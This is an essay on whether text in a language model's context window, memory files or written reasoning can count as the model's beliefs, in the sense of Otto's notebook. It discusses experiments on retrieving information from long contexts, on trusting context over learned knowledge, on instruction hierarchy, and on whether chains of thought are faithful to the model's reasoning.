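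On one theory, to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the museum were there. An agent that stores this sentence and wants to see the exhibition has that disposition. On another theory, a system has beliefs if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, and it would be hard to explain the party planner's many conversations without mentioning the party. A third theory, representationalism, requires more of the believer's internal states. In Jerry Fodor's version, they must have meaning, have effects, and largely conform to everyday generalizations about beliefs and desires. English sentences have meaning, and the ones in the memory stream affect the agent's behaviour roughly as everyday psychology predicts. Fodor also held that people think in a "language of thought", which for these agents is English, according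 to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

They allow for exceptions. Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief, so on his account an agent without consciousness is at best a borderline believer. Functionalists who define belief by the scientific psychology of humans might also deny that the agents have beliefs, because the agents work so differently from humans internally.

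This reasoning uses nothing like the parity principle. Clark and Chalmers needed the premise that location makes no difference because Otto's notebook lies outside him. The memory stream lies inside the agent, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can infer that the sentence is a belief directly from what it does, as one would with a pattern in Inga's brain. Rupert's case for the embedded view is also weaker here, because it favours keeping the ordinary boundary of the mind, and we have no such boundary for language agents.

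### Whether this wins by definition

Defining a language agent to include its files, and then concluding that the files are part of the agent, does look too easy. We could call Otto and his notebook together "Otto-plus" and say that the notebook is part of Otto-plus, but this would not persuade anyone who regards the notebook as a mere tool. They would say that Otto is the one with beliefs and that Otto-plus is just Otto and a notebook. A critic could equally say that only the model in a language agent thinks, and that the files are just tools it uses.

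The complaint is right that the definition alone makes the text part of the agent, but this doesn't make the text one of the agent's beliefs. A log that the harness writes and never loads is also part of the agent, yet it isn't one of the agent's beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore still need their claims about what the sentences do. Those claims could turn out to be false of a given agent, and it may matter here whether the model or the harness triggers retrieval.

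They also need a reason to draw the boundary around the whole agent, and they have a fairly good one. A language model by itself, they say, can't form memories or carry out long-term plans, and it may not have stable enough desires to count as an agent. Otto would still want to see the exhibition without his notebook, but if someone deleted the party planner's backstory and memory stream, nothing left would want a party. Chalmers's criteria also favour the agent, at least over periods longer than a conversation, because only the agent lasts that long and shows a consistent set of goals. The same criteria give much less support to Otto-plus, since Otto alone already does well on them. But this defence gets weaker as models improve, because a model that can pursue a goal steadily through a very long conversation without any memory file looks more like Otto, and its files more like his notebook.

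Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add a condition near the end of their paper that causes more trouble. They suggest that something has no beliefs of its own if the explanation of everything it does involves someone else's mental states about that very behaviour. They want to avoid attributing beliefs to fictional characters, even when a novelist carefully works out what each character would do given its beliefs and desires. They compare these characters to a marionette, which can behave in a very complicated way, but only because of the puppeteer's mental states about its behaviour. Microsoft would also lack beliefs under this condition, because when it sues Google, the lawyer who files the papers has beliefs about what Microsoft is doing.

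But a language agent acts because its harness has prompted a model for the agent's next action. If the model has beliefs about what the agent should do, then the agent is the marionette, and the line about 53rd Street is more like a novelist's notes on a character. So on this condition the agent can have beliefs only if the model has none about the agent's behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that bare models are agents, but their stated reason is that models may lack stable desires. A model with beliefs but no stable desires might still count as a puppeteer. Anyone who thinks that both the model and the agent have beliefs must weaken the condition and then find another way to deny beliefs to the novelist's characters.

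### Threads and quasi-beliefs

Chalmers's paper starts from the hundreds of emails he has received from people who have talked with a language model for weeks or months and believe that a new entity, which he calls "Aura", has emerged. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes at length passages in which Chalmers sets aside the dispute over whether such an entity really believes anything. He says that a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour, on a suitable scheme, as that of something with the belief. He uses this condition, which some philosophers offer as a theory of belief, only to define the new word.

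Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a Roomba vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the apartment. Congdon objects that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have quasi-desires, and that we must eventually decide whether a language model has the real thing. This seems fair, although Chalmers mainly needs the notion for the narrower purpose of identifying what has the quasi-beliefs. Otto's case requires us to decide whether a piece of text is part of what a belief consists in. The notion can't show this, because a system that reliably gives directions to 53rd Street quasi-believes that the museum is there whether the address is in its weights, its context window or a file.

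Chalmers's own answer to the question in his title is the thread, a series of instances linked by succession, or more exactly a series of the stages in which each instance handles one step. One instance succeeds another if it receives the earlier one's conversational history, together with the latest input and output, as its context. He illustrates this with *Severance*, a television series in which people have one personality at work and another at home. On a physical view of personal identity, the two are one person because they share a body, but on a psychological view, which bases identity on memories and other mental states, they may be two. Chalmers sympathizes with the psychological view for both humans and AI systems, so two conversations on the same hardware can involve two different quasi-agents.

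He describes succession, the relation that links instances into a thread, as "roughly a 'memory' relation", because each instance has memories from the last. But an instance remembers the last one by receiving the transcript, so it would be circular to use the thread to show that the transcript is memory. Someone who thinks the transcript is more like the notes one doctor leaves for the next can agree that the series exists but deny that it is a single believer.

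### Birch's objection and the reply to it

Jonathan Birch argues that the companion who seems to be there throughout a conversation is a "persisting interlocutor illusion". According to Beckmann and Butlin, he looks for the continuity in memory, belief, desire and character that many philosophers think makes someone the same person over time, and he judges the transcript and the weights much too weak a link to provide it. If anything in these systems is conscious, he thinks the only plausible candidates are single forward passes and the physical implementations of models.

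If Birch is right, the museum's address in a transcript is like a note passed between strangers. Each can use it, but it is nobody's standing belief, so the argument from Otto's notebook doesn't apply. One reply comes from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that most theories of belief don't require consciousness, so a thread or an agent might have beliefs even if no conscious subject lasts through the conversation.

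Beckmann and Butlin object more directly, arguing that attention streams, the links through which later tokens draw on earlier ones, carry far more than the transcript could, including something like intentions. Their example comes from work on Claude by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote a rhyming second line that began with "His hunger" and ended in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active at the line break, and it guided the choice of the words in between, even though the word did not appear in the transcript until the end of the second line.

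They also report a preliminary experiment of their own. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk like Aura and, without changing the text, shifted only the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier words by about 15% towards its usual assistant character. Then they asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one always called itself a "language model". On 12 further questions, scored from 0 (pure assistant) to 9 (pure Aura), the edit lowered the overall score from 5.5 to 2.1.

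This is good evidence that, while the cache exists, later steps depend on earlier internal states as well as on the words. The transcript and the weights determine everything in an unedited cache, as Birch could reply, but that doesn't make the link between steps thin. When the same weights process the same words, they also reproduce the plan to end on "rabbit".

The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose account of personal identity lies behind Chalmers's view, argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever their cause. So he would not have thought that being rebuilt from a record stops a mind from persisting, though perhaps it does. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* notes that Birch anticipates this appeal to Parfit and explicitly rejects it. The dispute is therefore at least partly about personal identity, and measuring the cache won't settle that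 part.

### The argument from a change of model

Beckmann and Butlin's reply to Birch also gives them an argument against Chalmers. In the swap after "His hunger", the new model builds its own states and may settle on a different rhyme, such as "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". The old states don't develop into the new ones through reasoning, but are all replaced at once. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably hosts two minds in succession, which is why they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. They concede that brain surgery could conceivably do something similar to a human, and that people could disagree about whether the patient survived. They also say that the argument assumes representationalism. Someone who attributes beliefs based only on behaviour may see no break.

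The argument works better for the rabbit than for the museum, because the museum's address is in the text, while nobody wrote down the plan to end on "rabbit" and the new model can only guess at it. Beckmann and Butlin themselves expect a new model to recreate some states with similar content, such as its representation of the conversation's topic, and an address that the user has stated is a good candidate too. The states would still differ in their encoding, but a functionalist can't give that difference much weight if they play the same role. But playing the same role isn't enough for a state to survive. If Inga and a friend both believe that the museum is on 53rd Street and the friend forgets, the friend's belief doesn't survive just because Inga still has hers.

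Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously a narrower bearer than the virtual instance. When a conversation drifts from the usual assistant to Aura, we might say that a new mind has replaced the old one, although the model and the transcript are the same. The new mind would have access to everything in the window from its first moment, including an address its predecessor wrote. They consider this a drawback of the proposal and compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain. Gage kept his memories, and the standard view is that he was still the same person.

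### The museum's address goes to a second model

Suppose neither model A nor model B learned a certain museum's address in training. A user tells model A that the museum is on 53rd Street and asks what to see there. After model A answers, the user asks for the nearest subway station, and the service sends this message to model B with the whole transcript. Model B names a station close to 53rd Street. Did a belief about the museum persist through the switch?

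If the bearer of the belief is the model, there was no belief to survive the switch, because the conversation changed neither model's weights. If the bearer is the forward pass, each pass formed its own momentary state from the text, both before and after the switch.

If the bearer is the virtual instance, model A's instance had a belief that ended (assuming that instances have beliefs at all), and model B's instance formed a new one with the same content. It would be misleading to call the second belief a copy, because the service copied only the words, and model B learned the address from them as a new doctor learns of a patient's allergy from the file. If the service instead sends the transcript to another server that runs model A, Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a second instance has reconstructed the first one's states, which is closer to copying, or a single instance has survived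 an interruption.

On the thread view, the quasi-belief survived because model B's run followed model A's and we can interpret the behaviour before and after in the same way. The thread can also continue without the quasi-belief, as it would have if model A had worked out the address in hidden reasoning that model B can't read.

If the belief belongs to a language agent whose harness has replaced model A with model B, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's account implies that the belief survived, provided that the agent did. This is because the sentence is still in the agent's stored text and still guides what the agent does. But if model B treated everything in the stored text as unreliable, the agent would no longer have the belief, even though the sentence would still be stored.

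All of this assumes that model A stops, but a user can also give the transcript to model B and keep talking to model A. Both continuations succeed the original conversation, but they can't both be identical to it, because they are distinct from each other. Here it does make sense to say that a thread's quasi-belief was copied, as it does for an agent's if someone duplicates its files. The copies are independent from then on, so if the user tells only model B that the museum has moved, model A will keep giving directions to 53rd Street.

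## Testing whether text in the context window is available and trusted

Once we have chosen a bearer, we can test how it uses a particular sentence. For text in the context window, the bearer will usually be the virtual instance or the thread. Otto filled his notebook himself, but a context window mixes the user's messages, web pages and the model's own output, so a notebook condition can hold for one sentence and fail for the next. Clark and Chalmers raise two similar cases but don't settle either. They ask whether Otto believes an entry that someone else has slipped into his notebook, and whether a reader believes what is on the page in front of her before she reads it.

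The Museum of Modern Art's true address makes a poor test because a large model has very probably learned in training that the museum is on 53rd Street, and will say so whether or not the window contains the address. Twin Otto's mistaken address is a better test. If the window contains "the museum is on 51st Street" and the model answers "51st", the answer almost certainly came from the text. The address of an invented museum also works, because the model can't have learned a different one in training.

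### Whether the model can find the sentence

Otto can't read his notebook in the dark and doesn't have it in the shower. Clark and Chalmers still count the information in it as available, because he can easily get it in most situations where he needs it. Text in the context window seems even more available, since a standard transformer can use every earlier token when it produces a new one.

But the earlier tokens compete for attention. The model gives each one a score s for how well its key fits the current query, and token i then receives the share

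exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + ... + exp(sₜ)).

"51st" gets nearly all of the attention, even in a very long window, if it fits the query far better than anything else, but it gets at most one eleventh if the street numbers of ten other museums fit equally well. This is only a rough guide because a large model combines thousands of such queries, but it suggests that similar text should do more harm than length alone.

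The best-known evidence that models use their context unevenly comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues placed the information a model needed at different depths in a long context. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), accuracy was high when the information was at the beginning or end and much lower when it was in between. On RULER, a benchmark from 2024, accuracy fell from over 95% at 4,000 tokens to under 70% at 128,000.

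Newer models do better, but not in every setting. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, hid a school mathematics problem in up to 64,000 tokens of other text and moved it from the end to the middle, with 50 problems per condition. When the other text was similar problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell from 96% to 8% at 64,000 tokens. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell only from 100% to 68%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 stayed within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem at the end. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models dropped by 16 to 56 points.

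In many of these errors, the models seem to have answered the wrong question rather than lost the text. When the problem was in the middle of the context, 76% of the wrong answers from the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token context brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their usual accuracy at that position. The models may have used the final position to identify which problem to solve. If so, the experiment overstates the difficulty of the museum example, because a user who asks where the museum is has already told the model what to look for.

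In an experiment closer to the museum case, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) gave models a false statement about a country's capital, then filler, then a question about that capital. In the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, the false statement had less influence as true sentences about other countries' capitals accumulated. Unrelated prose about plant cells didn't have this effect in the larger Pythia models. This fits the point about competition, although the true sentences may also have made the false one less credible. Position doesn't always matter. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found that models followed the middle instructions in a list about as reliably as the first and last.

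Researchers disagree about what causes the dip in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the transformer's structure and calls it inevitable. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with the 2023 study, attributes the dip to the kinds of retrieval the training data require and denies that the model loses information. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts substantially reduces the dip, which is evidence that it isn't inevitable in any strong sense. The dispute matters here because text in the middle might still be part of the model's memory if it is only harder to use, but not if the model has lost it.

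Clark and Chalmers say a poor link to memory would count against Lucy's belief only if she struggled to recall the address, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve it. A model that finds the address only when someone repeats it at the end of the prompt is a bit like Lucy with her psychotherapist. We can test whether the museum sentence is available by putting it at several depths among other museums' addresses and asking for the street. The sentence is available if the model is as accurate as it is when the sentence comes just before the question. If the model often names another museum's street, the sentence isn't available, at least in a prompt of that length and among those addresses.

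### Whether the model takes the sentence as true

Otto reads "53rd Street" in his notebook and starts walking without verifying the address. To test whether models treat their context the same way, researchers insert a statement that contradicts what the model learned in training.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. On average, the models answered with the capital learned in training 30% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Adding a fluent passage in support of the false claim made every model more likely to accept it. The wording of the question also had a large effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an opening such as "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of learned answers by 95 percentage points.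 Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that whether a model answers from its context or its weights is not a stable property of the model.

More capable models can be even more likely to follow the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each question. In a second version, the model gave its own answer in an earlier turn, before it saw the sentence. A third version used 100 of the questions and told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of answers that followed the wrong sentence.

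| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

Without any document, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, so many of the answers they abandoned were probably weak guesses. When a model had already answered, it was more likely to resist the wrong sentence if the subject was well known. Claude followed the wrong sentence 95% of the time on the most obscure third of the questions and 72% of the time on the most popular third.

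The first column is weak evidence of automatic endorsement, because a passage followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, which someone can answer correctly without believing the passage. The last column supports this interpretation, since Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly stopped using the sentence when the instruction changed. If Clark and Chalmers are right, telling Otto to use his own knowledge shouldn't stop him from using his notebook, because he keeps that knowledge there. The instruction would therefore be a good test of endorsement if it didn't also warn the model about errors.

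Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that models can't always ignore the text, even when told to. They asked GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions and told it to rely on its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. GPT-5.5 was much more resistant in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, which may be partly because the material was different. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences with randomly chosen wrong answers, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, while Sun and colleagues used full passages on questions with more than one defensible answer.

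People can also be influenced by claims they don't accept. Someone can know that an advertisement exaggerates and still buy the product. So a drop in accuracy shows that the text affected the answer, but not that the model took it as true.

The kind of fact matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context changes models' answers least for facts that change over time or are in dispute, even though facts that change are the ones that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect among more stable facts. A museum's address is a stable fact, so a model's resistance to "51st Street" probably depends more on how often the real address appeared in its training data.

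### Trust depends on where the text came from

Developers train language models to treat parts of the context window differently, whereas Otto treats every entry in his notebook alike. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks the sources in an agent's context from highest to lowest: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's message, conversation history, and the output of tools such as web search. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher source. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's published rule that its models should treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool output "as information rather than instructions".

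The purpose is to stop a web page from taking control of the model. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a developer who tells an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The developer's instruction gives the checker authority, which a document does not gain merely by claiming to contain an authoritative decision.

These rankings govern which instructions a model obeys, but they may not govern which statements it accepts. A model could refuse an order in a web page and still rely on the page for a museum's opening hours. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested acceptance more directly by showing 13 models two tables that disagreed about a person, building or event, each attributed to a source. The subjects were invented so that the models couldn't answer from their weights. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals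 and social media users, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference.

A sentence can be in the window and easy to find without the model accepting it. Training a model to doubt its context makes it safer and less like Otto, who trusts his notebook automatically. To test endorsement, we can put "the museum is on 51st Street" in the window and ask for help with a visit in several ways. The model endorses the sentence if it uses 51st Street in every answer without comment, but not if it looks the address up elsewhere, points out a conflict with what it learned in training, or gives the address only as something the user said.

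### Whether the model wrote the sentence

We can't directly apply the tentative condition of past endorsement to a model, because nobody can currently establish that a model consciously endorses anything. The closest condition we can test is that the model itself wrote the sentence as an assertion.

A model may not have written all the text in its reply. A developer can write the opening, called a prefill, and the model then continues from it. A model may also write text it doesn't endorse. Because of sampling, a model that gave "53rd" a probability of 95% and "51st" 3% will occasionally write "51st". Models also write fiction and repeat what users tell them.

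The provider's logs can show who wrote a sentence, but the evidence is mixed on whether the model itself can tell. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few possible next tokens. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

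Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B whether someone had prefilled its reply. For example, the user might ask it to think of a food, and they would start its reply with "Haggis is". The model could usually report the prefill. They then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's prompt with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. In four of the five topics tested, the probability that the model reported a prefill fell from at least 56% to under 1%. The model apparently compares the words in its reply with a stored trace of what it was going to say.

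Models are much worse at recognising their own writing when the conversation is missing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that most models fell below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a given text, largely because they rarely said yes. They were also close to chance at picking the author from ten models. Other experiments have been more encouraging. In one described in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), researchers found a direction in a small Llama model's internal vectors that they could use to make the model claim or deny having written a text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this kind of recognition "amnesic" because the model can't recall the writing and has to infer authorship from style. This is similar to Otto recognising his handwriting in a notebook entry he has forgotten making.

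Authorship seems to affect how a model uses text. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, GPT-5.5 followed the wrong sentence 98% of the time when a single message told it what it had answered before, but only 84% of the time when the same answer appeared as its own earlier turn. This might be because the words were the model's own or because they were labeled as the assistant's turn. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but prefilling the assistant's turn with another model's answer would.

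There are good reasons not to require past endorsement. Someone who walks past the museum on the way to work may believe there is a shop next door without ever having thought about it. Clark and Chalmers suggest in a footnote that the condition could be dropped, or that history could keep some role as long as present features matter more. Nobody asks whether a model endorsed what it learned in training before counting that as something it believes, so for models it would also be unfair to demand past endorsement of text just because the text is outside the weights.

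However, the dropped condition was the only one that clearly separated Otto's entries from a sentence someone else had slipped in. Without it, a false address from a stranger can become part of the system's memory as soon as the model accepts it without question. It seems right to accept this, since people also acquire false beliefs from strangers. Authorship is then evidence about how the model will treat a sentence, but a sentence can be a belief whoever wrote it.

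### Whether the sentence guides what the model does

The remaining notebook condition is constant use. Every pass includes the window, so the test for a model is whether the sentence changes what it does whenever the museum's location matters. Repeating the address on request isn't enough, because a model could output "51st Street" when asked and then plan a route to 53rd.

Whether a model's stated beliefs fit its decisions at all is a question that Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, set out to answer. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to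 test the patient or accept a bet. They then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). This means that a higher degree of belief must always make "yes" more likely. The model can still be noisy, and the point at which it switches to "yes" can differ from one prompt to another.

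For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the answers ordered the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. For the best models, one stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers together. The strongest models also came close to applying the odds they were given. For example, if a bet wins two points when a player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise, a model should accept whenever it puts the chance above one third, because the bet then gains points on average. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to make the same choice when it was presented as a bet.

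This shows that the answers are consistent with each other, but not that any particular sentence in the window makes them consistent. Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments comes closer to showing that. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. An observer could also usually predict a decision better from answers given after the same reasoning than from answers given after different reasoning. The weights and the case were identical, so the text caused the difference, though perhaps not through the steps it describes.

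Smolin and Wilder's method is useful here because it compares answers to several related questions instead of relying on one, though they point out that a skeptic could accept all of their results and still deny that models have beliefs. For the museum, we can prepare two copies of a conversation that differ only in whether the sentence says 51st or 53rd Street. We then ask the model in each copy for walking directions, the nearest station, a calendar entry and advice on where to have lunch. The sentence guides action if these answers change together, but fails the test if only the answer to "where is the museum?" changes.

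### The museum sentence from three sources

Suppose "the museum is on 51st Street" appears in three conversations with a current model. In the first, the user asserts it. In the second, it is quoted in a web page the model fetched. In the third, the model wrote it earlier in the conversation. The table shows the most likely results, based on the evidence above.

| Source | Available? | Taken as true? | Past endorsement? | Guides action? |
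|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's claim | Yes, unless the window is long and full of similar addresses | Often, but less reliably for a famous museum | None by the model | Probably, if the model doesn't object |
| Quotation in a web page | Less reliably, since pages are long and may list other museums | Depends on the page's apparent credibility and on repetition | None by the model | Only if the model adopts the address for its own planning |
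| Model's own statement | Yes, as long as the harness keeps it in the window | More readily, to judge by how models defend earlier answers | Yes in a weak sense, if it wasn't a prefill or a sampling accident | Probably, but only an edit can show it |

If the user's claim passes the other tests, it shouldn't be excluded just because the model hadn't endorsed it before. The model is then in much the same position as Inga, who may have first heard the address from a friend. If the model replies that the user must be mistaken, the claim is still available and affects the conversation, but it records the user's belief, not the model's.

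When the address comes from a web page, the model may well write "according to this page, the museum is on 51st Street". The two-step description that Clark rejected for Otto is then accurate, because the model treats the page as evidence and can go on to doubt it. If the model later gives directions to 51st Street without mentioning the page, the two-step description no longer has an advantage.

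The model's own earlier statement is the strongest candidate for something like an entry in Otto's notebook, but it is also the easiest to misjudge. If the model wrote "53rd Street" and then gave directions there, it may have relied on that text or produced the address again from its weights. We can find out which by changing its earlier words to "51st Street", rebuilding the cache and asking for directions again. If the new directions lead to 51st Street, the model was relying on what it had written. If they still lead to 53rd, the model is more like Inga, who would have remembered the address even without writing it on her hand.

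## Testing whether written reasoning does the work it describes

A chain of thought records facts such as the museum's address, but it also describes how the model is reaching its answer. If a sentence in it is part of the system's thinking, the answer must depend on that sentence, and must do so because of what the sentence says. Suppose a model writes that the museum is on 53rd Street and that a certain station is therefore the closest, and then recommends that station. The written sentences could have contributed in three ways:

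- They may carry the computation. The model writes down the street, and later passes use the written street to find the station.
- They may report a computation that happened elsewhere. The model settles on the station while it processes the user's question and then writes an explanation, which may or may not be accurate.
- They may help only by their length. Each extra token gives the model another set of vectors to compute with, and a row of dots would have helped just as much.

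A model uses text that carries its computation the way a person working out a route uses a mental note. A report is closer to a person's account of their thinking, and filler is closer to extra time to think. One chain of reasoning can contain all three, so it's better to test individual sentences than whole chains where possible.

### Why long computations have to pass through text

Five envelopes lie in a row, and the one in position 2 contains the museum's address. Someone swaps the envelopes in positions 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 5 and 1, then 3 and 2. A model that writes down where the address is after each swap will write 4, 4, 5, 1, 1 and answer "position 1". It can't find the answer just by counting swaps, because their order matters. Swapping 2 and 4 and then 4 and 5 puts the address in position 5, but doing those two swaps in the reverse order puts it in position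 4.

A single forward pass probably can't do this if the list is long enough. Each layer builds on the results of the layers below it, so a model with 80 layers has only about 80 rounds in which one result can depend on another. A longer list adds tokens to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds. The model gets more rounds only by writing. Once it has written "5", the next pass can start from the 5 and use all 80 layers on what comes next.

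A model can still track many moves in a single pass. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a similar problem with 60 possible states instead of five. Without written steps, a model with 2 layers kept track for about 8 moves, one with 4 layers for about 30, and one with 8 layers for about 110. So the argument from depth shows that a model needs written steps once the sequence is long enough, but not that a large model needs them for five swaps.

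In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute if they write a certain number of tokens before answering, where that number depends on the input length, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably don't include tracking the envelopes |
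| About log n | Only problems in L, so perhaps slightly more |
| About n | Any problem that a finite automaton can solve, including the envelopes |
| Up to a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size, whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs. L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and P is the class it can solve in time bounded by a power of that length. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and changes state as it reads its input in order. The envelope problem needs an automaton with five states.

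These rows come from a more general result. With t(n) written tokens, a transformer can solve every problem that a Turing machine solves in t(n) steps. A Turing machine can simulate that transformer in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, or with memory of about t(n) + log n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that with no limit on the tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

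The construction treats the chain much as Turing treated his worker's notes. The written tokens keep track of the machine's state and the contents of its tape. To take the next step, the model must find what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape. That position is the sum of all earlier moves, but attention takes averages, so at token i the model gets the position divided by i. Because the divisor differs from token to token, Merrill and Sabharwal remove it with a function φ(x, y), which rescales the vector (x, y, −x, −y) to length 1. For every i, φ(x/i, 1/i) = φ(x, 1), and the dot product φ(q, 1) · φ(k, 1) equals 1 only if q = k. A query for the current position therefore matches exactly the tokens that the model wrote for that position. The text is part of the computation in this construction, because each step looks up the results of earlier ones.

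These results concern what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training may not find. The proofs that written tokens add computational power also assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how standard transformers normalise their vectors.

### Whether the complexity assumptions still stand

The claim that one pass can't track the envelopes depends on an unproved assumption, that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹. Circuits for NC¹ use gates with two inputs, but their depth may grow with log n. Such a circuit can combine eight swaps in three rounds by merging them in pairs, then merging the results in pairs until one is left. If fixed depth were always enough for problems of this kind, one pass might be enough too. Mathematicians already know fixed-depth circuits for four or fewer envelopes, so the assumption matters only for five or more. For harder problems,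 such as whether a driver can get from one place to another on one-way streets, Merrill and Sabharwal assume that another class, NL, is larger than TC⁰. For chains of about log n tokens, they assume that NL is also larger than L.

Several well-known conjectures in complexity theory were refuted or proved in 2026, but the assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹ seems to stand. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerned the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, on the blog Computational Complexity, 2026). Merrill and Sabharwal don't name that hypothesis among the assumptions for these results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists manuscripts by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory, but no entry on TC⁰ and NC¹. In November, Anthropic proved that VP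 ≠ VNP, a conjecture about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). In September, He and colleagues described the question of TC⁰ and NC¹ as open, and none of these later results answers it.

He and colleagues also give a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a conjecture. If a model stores each number with a fixed number of bits, then in one pass over a long enough list of zeros and ones, it can do little better than chance at telling whether the number of ones is odd. Real models do store numbers this way, but the list may have to be far longer than any they process in practice.

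### Erasing and shuffling the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues truncated models' chains of thought, corrupted them and replaced them with other text to see whether the answers changed. Gaskin's *Egocentric Speech in Children and Machines* reports that they found faithfulness varied with model size and task difficulty, and was greatest within a certain range of difficulty. He and colleagues point out that such experiments are hard to interpret, because if accuracy falls, the model may have lost something it needed, or the pass that produces the answer may process strange text poorly.

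Their remedy is to use tasks with a known ceiling on accuracy without a chain, which they define as the highest accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach. If someone replaces a chain with text that doesn't depend on what the chain said, the model has to get from the question to the answer using only the replacement and a few forward passes. Together these have fixed depth, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained. A fixed-depth process also couldn't have written a chain that lifts a model above the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the model gets 80% right. Then the chains from any fixed-depth process must differ from the model's own by at least 0.6, on a scale where 0 means that the two sources produce each chain equally often and 1 means that they have no chains in common.

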